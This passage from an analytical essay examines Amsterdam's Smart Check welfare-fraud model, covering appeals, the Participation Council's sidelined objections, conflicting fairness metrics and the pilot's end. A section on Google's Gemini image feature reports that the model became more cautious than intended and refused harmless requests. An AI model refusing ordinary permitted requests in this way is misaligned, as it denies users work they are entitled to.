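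The researchers conclude that letting people adjust an algorithm's decision isn't enough to make it seem fair, but they don't report a direct comparison between the algorithm alone and the algorithm with adjustments. With about 47 people in each group, that comparison would have a margin of error of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Wang and colleagues' larger experiment is consistent with the researchers' conclusion, since staff review had no significant effect.

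Smart Check gave human reviewers much more control than a 10% adjustment would. According to the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. This didn't reassure Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association. He feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". Staff who can overrule a model may still rarely do so, and the city wrote instructions and trained its employees to keep them from relying too much on Smart Check.

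None of these experiments gave participants a right of appeal. There is reason to expect one to help, because the chance to correct mistakes is one of Leventhal's six criteria for a fair procedure. But its value would depend on when people could use it. A welfare applicant could appeal a rejection, but appealing an investigation after it had taken place would not help her. By the time the city cleared her, officials might have read her bank statements and visited her home, and her payments might have arrived late.

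Under Ragnedda and Ruiu's test, which covers some of this, auditors would check that people can challenge the data and the classification, reach a responsible human decision-maker and get a timely remedy. For Smart Check, that would have meant telling an applicant that the model had flagged her and letting her respond before an investigation began. This would also have warned applicants who were committing fraud, which may be why an enforcement department would hesitate to do it.

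### Having no say

The Participation Council wanted a say in whether the system should exist. An appeal doesn't provide that, because it only gives one person a say in one decision. The council influenced which variables the model used, but the city went ahead with the pilot against its advice.

De Koning doubts that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, and says there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may be right. If no version of the model could have satisfied the council, asking it to comment on the variables could not have led to acceptance.

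Elected politicians had little say either. City council members learned about the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party, felt officials were informing the council instead of asking it to decide. She praised the staff's many protocols but thought they obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified.

This seems to be common. *Catching the bad apples to keep up the good work*, a study of Dutch municipal council meetings from 2016 to 2023, found that members rarely discussed such systems except in response to scandals or criticism. Officials and politicians also split the subject into technical, ethical and political parts and dealt with each in a different document or meeting. Each part can then look well handled even though nobody debates whether the city should use these systems at all.

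The way a city describes a consultation can also hide disagreement. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* lists Smart Check as an example and credits the Participation Council with "valuable input". The platform's longer account shows that the council advised the city to stop, but someone who read only the summary would probably think recipients had helped design a system they supported.

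In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. According to the official decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), an evaluation had found that the arrangement wasn't working properly. The decision doesn't mention Smart Check. In it, the city promised a new system and said it would consult organisations that represent recipients in the meantime.

### Disagreement about what is fair

People can also share an organisation's concern for fairness and reject its way of measuring it. Lighthouse Reports gives results for Smart Check's original model on four measures:

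| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth, since a flag was more likely to be wrong when the person was Dutch. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It considered the fourth too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

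A model can rarely satisfy both. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in another need investigating, and the model finds 80% of them in each group. If it also wrongly flags 10 people in each group, it meets the city's standard. But those 10 are 20% of the 50 people it flags in the first group and 29% of the 34 it flags in the second. When Amsterdam corrected its model on the second measure, the gap on the fourth grew substantially. The correction also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

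The Participation Council had a different idea of fairness from any of these. It objected to using age as a sign of risk, whatever the effect on error rates. De Zwart warned that even if the model treated migrants fairly as a whole, it might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. So the city could have met its own standard and still not satisfied either of them.

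Google had a more public dispute of this kind in February 2024. It had just added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that generated pictures of people, and had adjusted the feature to show a diverse range of people. Users soon shared historically false results, such as Black and Asian soldiers in Second World War German uniforms. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, the pictures often played down or left out White people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people within about three weeks of the launch.

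In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, wrote that the company had adjusted Gemini to show a range of people because it has users all over the world. Someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the adjustment "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that Google hadn't wanted it to refuse to show any particular group.

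By this account, the episode was mostly a mistake in execution. Google wanted variety when a request left the choice open and accuracy when it didn't, but the feature failed to distinguish the two kinds of request. People annoyed by the historical inaccuracies had no reason to reject that aim. Others object to a company deciding that pictures of football players should be diverse, and they would have been annoyed even if the feature had worked perfectly. If Google had dropped the adjustment, it would have faced complaints about stereotypes instead. Laboratories that publish political-bias scores have a similar problem, because people disagree about what neutrality requires.

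The backlash is also weak evidence of how most users felt. Strange pictures spread quickly online, while someone who asked for a picture of a dog walker and got a sensible one had little reason to post it.

### Refusal as a result

Rejection is sometimes the right result of a consultation, though it has been treated here as a failure. If a city asks welfare recipients whether it should score their applications, they have to be able to say no. Stopping Smart Check was also substantive fairness work, and the city did it before the model had processed more than 1,600 applications.

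Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of whether fairness work has succeeded. A city could raise it by consulting a friendlier panel or by telling its critics less. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how Amsterdam instead handed over its code and documents as soon as the journalists asked, when it was confident that the model was fair. This created a detailed public record of its failure, while cities that had never tested their models for bias had no test results to release.

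It isn't clear that the consultation stopped Smart Check, though. Open Research Amsterdam credits the city council and says its concerns matched those of the Participation Council. But Groot Wassink ended the pilot 20 months after the Participation Council advised him to, and he cited the risk of discrimination. If the pilot had gone well, the city might have kept the model despite the recipients' objections.

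Rejecting an AI system can also leave people with something worse. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that going back was also a decision. The Participation Council had up to 15 members, while the city had about 35,000 welfare recipients. Some recipients, such as women whom caseworkers had wrongly sent for investigation, might have wanted the city to keep working on the model.

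Van der Vliet answers that the council had always said the existing process was discriminatory. Opposing Smart Check didn't commit the council to defending the caseworkers, and the city could have corrected their bias without a model. The city promised a report on the subject but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.
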